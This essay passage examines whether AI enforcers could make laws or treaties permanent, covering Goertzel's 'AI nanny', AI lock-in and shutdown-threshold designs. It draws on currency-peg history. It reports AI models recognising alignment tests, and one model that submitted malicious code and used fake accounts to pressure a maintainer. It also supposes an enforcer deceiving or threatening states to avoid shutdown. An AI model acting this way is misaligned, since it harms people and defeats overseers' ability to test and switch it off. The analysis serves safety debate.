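The nanny would give people time to work out how to create a much more powerful AI safely. Goertzel admits that the 200-year term is arbitrary. When it ends, power passes to another AI, so people would have to decide before then what that AI should be like. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considers a nanny that would permanently prevent dramatically superhuman AI.

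### Would the old ways out still work?

Suppose that AI systems replaced all the police, soldiers and inspectors who enforce a law. When Argentina ended convertibility in 2002, its central bank stopped selling dollars at the old rate because its staff followed the new law. If the founders had given AI enforcers the goal of enforcing the original law, the AI would have no reason to follow a new one, and a vote by Congress to repeal the original would change nothing. If the founders had instead told the AI to enforce whatever law Congress had most recently passed, repeal would work as it does now. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting.

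Evasion would be much harder to hide. Ecuador's central bank lent the government billions of dollars while inflation stayed low, but an AI that could read every account would have noticed at once. But an AI that enforced only the wording of Argentina's Convertibility Law would have let the provinces keep printing patacones, because the law restricted only the central bank. To stop them, it would have to enforce the law's purpose, and the founders would have to trust its judgment of what that purpose was. Closing the loophole would also have hurt people, because the patacones let provinces without pesos pay their employees.

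People could still contest the AI's authority, but they would have little to bargain with. Germany's constitutional court can put pressure on the EU's Court of Justice because the EU relies on German judges to apply its law. An AI with its own police would not need judges, so argument would work only if the founders had made it willing to listen. Goertzel's nanny would be instructed to listen, but it would also decide which arguments were good. Goertzel accepts that it might misunderstand the instruction.

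Attacks by people who expect exit would probably disappear. Someone who sells a pegged currency is betting that the government will abandon the peg, and nobody would make a similar bet against an enforcer everyone believed was loyal and unbeatable. Countries might instead rush to act before the handover. A country that expected a permanent ban on a weapon next year would have a reason to build it this year, and governments would bargain harder over terms they could never change.

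A superintelligent enforcer could lose its will to enforce, as the IMF did when it kept paying Argentina. It would have no loans to recover or voters to please, but concern for the people it governs could have the same effect. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, an AI that cared about human welfare and chose the best action afresh each day would protect any houses built there, and people who foresaw this would build them. To avoid this time inconsistency, the AI would have to value keeping the rule, or keeping its earlier commitments, even when an exception would help everyone affected, but it would then keep a harmful rule too.

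Two countries could renegotiate an AI-enforced treaty if its founders had told the AI to follow the treaty as amended. Founders who distrusted their successors might leave out this instruction, because later governments in both countries might agree to end the treaty. States that cannot leave also cannot threaten to leave to get better terms, or leave and later return, as about half of the states that quit international organisations do. Nor could people discover that they can manage without the rule. Britain learned after 1992 that it could keep inflation low without a currency peg, but an AI enforcing the peg would have prevented this.

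### Where the human record applies

Until AI systems have replaced people in the jobs that matter, an AI enforcer would have many of the High Representative's problems. People would make its chips and run its power stations, and governments would grant its authority and could withdraw it. Officials who disliked its decisions could delay repairs or refuse to connect it to the systems it needed.

Large groups rarely founded an organisation in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, partly because one player could block it. Getting all of the world's governments to agree to create a superintelligent enforcer might be harder still, so a few powerful states would be more likely to impose one on the rest. Some governments might also agree without understanding the terms, as Pakistan did with investment treaties. Once the enforcer was running, the damage from leaving could grow unnoticed, as it did with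 Argentina's dollar contracts. If hospitals, courts and power grids came to rely on the enforcer, switching it off could become dangerous long before it could resist.

If several states or AIs held power, agreements between them would still depend on each side expecting to do better by keeping them. A state that secretly retrained its treaty-following agents would risk its partners noticing and retaliating. A state bound by two AI enforcers might use one as a reason to disobey the other, as Spain has done with the EU and the arbitrators. The argument that an institution could defend itself for millions of years assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. But divided power could also be very stable. MacAskill points out that if defence became much easier than attack, each power could keep what it held indefinitely.

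The currency boards, courts and treaties in the earlier cases survived because people who could have ended or disabled them chose not to. We therefore cannot use those cases to predict whether a rule would last once loyal AI systems could make their own chips, generate their own power and defeat any opponent.

Staying in an agreement also shows commitment only if a country is able to leave. When Estonia kept its currency board through a 14 percent fall in output, lenders learned that it valued the peg more than the relief it could have gained by leaving. If an AI had made leaving impossible, they would have learned nothing about Estonia's intentions from its staying. Agreeing to such an enforcer would still show that the founders were sincere, because a government that planned to cheat would not sign. But the agreement would also bind later generations, who never consented to it.

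The option to exit also limits how badly others can treat a member, because even a weak state will leave if the majority mistreats it enough. If the state could not leave, whoever controlled the enforcer or wrote its rules could take as much as those rules allowed.

The record is also still useful for judging whether a rule should last. Argentina had good reasons to fix its currency to the dollar in 1991, but ten years later the rule was helping to ruin the economy. A perfect enforcer would have removed the fear of devaluation, which drove much of the run on the banks, but it would not have made Argentine exports cheaper or persuaded anyone to lend to the government.

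### What permanence could protect

Permanence is most attractive for preventing disasters that humanity might not survive even once. Suppose a ban on engineered plagues has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and any failure would be catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. A state that leaves a whaling commission can rejoin it later, but rejoining a ban on plagues would not undo a plague. Goertzel adds that technology lets small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, so agreements among governments may not be enough.

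A permanent rule could also protect basic rights, such as freedom from slavery or torture. Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to prevent worse forms of lock-in. Without it, a dictator could build a loyal AI police force and use it to stay in power for ever.

But people who write permanent rules may have terrible values. Madison, whose ghost MacAskill imagines consulting, owned slaves. The constitution he helped to write stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and forbade amending that clause before then. Americans abolished slavery by amending the constitution in 1865, after a civil war. An AI enforcing the intentions of 1787 might have prevented both the war and the amendment. We probably hold some beliefs that our descendants will find just as shocking, and we don't know which ones.

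A rule with good aims can fail in conditions the founders did not foresee. A permanent ban on engineered viruses could stop doctors from using a modified virus to cure a disease that didn't exist when the founders wrote the ban. The founders could add an exception for medicine, but someone would have to decide what counts as medicine. The theory of escape clauses suggests that a narrow exception is easier to police but misses some emergencies. A very capable AI could judge many of these cases better than a court can, but the outcome would then depend entirely on the AI's judgment and loyalty.

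The enforcer might also have the wrong goal. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarizes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. Goertzel replies that a nanny would be much easier to build because it wouldn't redesign itself. But a fixed goal can still be wrong. For example, the nanny has to predict what a strong majority of people would oppose, and a mistake could affect everyone.

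Finnveden and colleagues have a better reply. They think lock-in needs only a simple form of alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. The AI could be about as capable as people, and a dominant institution could take its time because it would have no competitors. This reply works less well for a superintelligent enforcer, because it relies partly on catching a disloyal AI with testers who are at least as capable as the AI they test. For more capable systems, they hope that many copies of a slightly weaker AI could check each new one.

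They also argue that if people keep building more powerful AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling. Without a deliberately designed enforcer, we may therefore end up worse off than we are now. This is a good reason to work on alignment, but not to hand power to an AI before anyone can verify its goals.

### Can anyone check its loyalty?

The best current evidence comes from attempts to check much weaker systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting its models' behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also says this could be wrong, because the models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes and might recognize tests more often.

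Three researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

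People would choose a superintelligent enforcer for its capability, so they couldn't rely on limited capability to make it safe. They would need direct evidence about its goals, the kind METR found weakest.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered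 that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model would behave worse elsewhere.

A model can also recognize a rule without following it. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Its later investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Adding this information did not reduce the attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

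*Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar gap in legal work. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could correctly explain how to identify a rule of customary international law. But when they asked the models how they had reached their own answers, they learned that the models had used a general literature search that included unsuitable sources. A treaty-following agent could give a convincing legal argument that had little to do with how it made its decision.

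Anyone who doubted Argentina's promise in 1991 could test it by exchanging australes for dollars the same day. People could not test an enforcer's loyalty this way, because what matters is what it will do once nobody can stop it. Years of good behaviour while people could switch it off would be some evidence, but a disloyal AI that understood its position would behave well then too.

### Designing a way out

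A fixed expiry date would protect later generations from living under the founders' rule forever. Human governments are bad at keeping such dates. Britain's suspension of gold payments in 1797 was supposed to last a few months but lasted 24 years. A loyal AI might keep the date more reliably. But people would know the date and prepare for it, as workers and firms do in Giavazzi and Pagano's model, where inflation peaks just before a realignment. A government that expected a weapons ban to end in 2060 could spend the 2050s training weapons scientists.

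A short, renewable term avoids some of this, because nobody knows in advance when the ban will end. If the arrangement lapses unless people actively renew it, its supporters have to keep making their case. But MacAskill's escape velocity remains a danger, since an enforcer or its allies could use each term to secure the next. Renewal protects people only if they can still refuse it and have kept the skills and institutions to manage without the enforcer.

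Transferring power in stages would let people correct mistakes while the enforcer was weak. They might start with agents that refuse to help with a few banned weapons, then let AI inspectors search laboratories, and much later let AI systems make arrests. But early success could be misleading, as it was when Argentina's peg survived the crisis of 1995. Each stage should include a test in which obeying the rule is against a powerful government's interests, and a rehearsal of switching the system off. Argentina could not have rehearsed leaving its peg without causing a run on the banks. Rehearsing a shutdown of AI weapons inspections would not cause a run, but a government could use the rehearsal to hide something, so human inspectors would have to take over while it lasted.

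Democratic amendment would let people correct a mistaken rule without a revolution, but the threshold for amendment matters a great deal. Slovakia amended its constitution in 2025 with exactly the votes required, so copying its threshold could let a brief majority end a ban on catastrophic weapons. Sweden's old gold laws required parliament to pass a change twice, with an election in between, which gave voters time to reconsider. A global version of Sweden's rule could also require majorities in most regions of the world.

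The vote would need protection from the enforcer. Poland's government changed its constitutional court by replacing judges, and an AI that could influence what people read and believe might similarly change how they vote. MacAskill warns that future rulers could design new beings, including AIs, to support the regime. If those beings could vote, an election might reflect only what their designers wanted. Goertzel's nanny would raise a similar problem without bad intentions, because it would predict what most people would oppose instead of asking them.

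The founders could also give a separate group the power to switch the enforcer off. Suppose five countries each control part of what it needs to run. Over a decade, each has a 10 percent chance of wanting to shut down an enforcer that is working well, and an 80 percent chance of acting against one that has gone wrong. If they decide independently, the chances of a shutdown are:

| Countries needed | Enforcer is working well | Enforcer has gone wrong |
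|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | More than 99% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of the five countries to agree looks much better than requiring only one or all five. Any single member could disable the WTO's appeal body, and the United States did. If all five had to agree, one country could keep everyone under a bad enforcer, perhaps because it benefited from the enforcer's mistakes.

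But real countries would not decide independently. Abandoning its peg did less damage to Sweden's reputation once Britain and Italy had left the ERM. Similarly, one country's decision to shut down the enforcer could make it easier for others to follow. A superintelligent enforcer could also persuade, threaten or deceive several countries at once, which would make the figures in the last column far too optimistic.

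The power to revoke also has to be physical, because a vote to switch the enforcer off would have no effect if AI soldiers guarded the switch. The five countries would have to keep control of something the enforcer couldn't replace, such as chip factories or power stations, and the rule would have to stop it from building its own. This would leave the enforcer weak enough for three determined governments to stop, so its promises would be only as reliable as those governments. People who want an unbreakable ban on catastrophic weapons would not be satisfied, but this arrangement would leave a way to recover if the ban, or the AI enforcing it, turned out to be a mistake.
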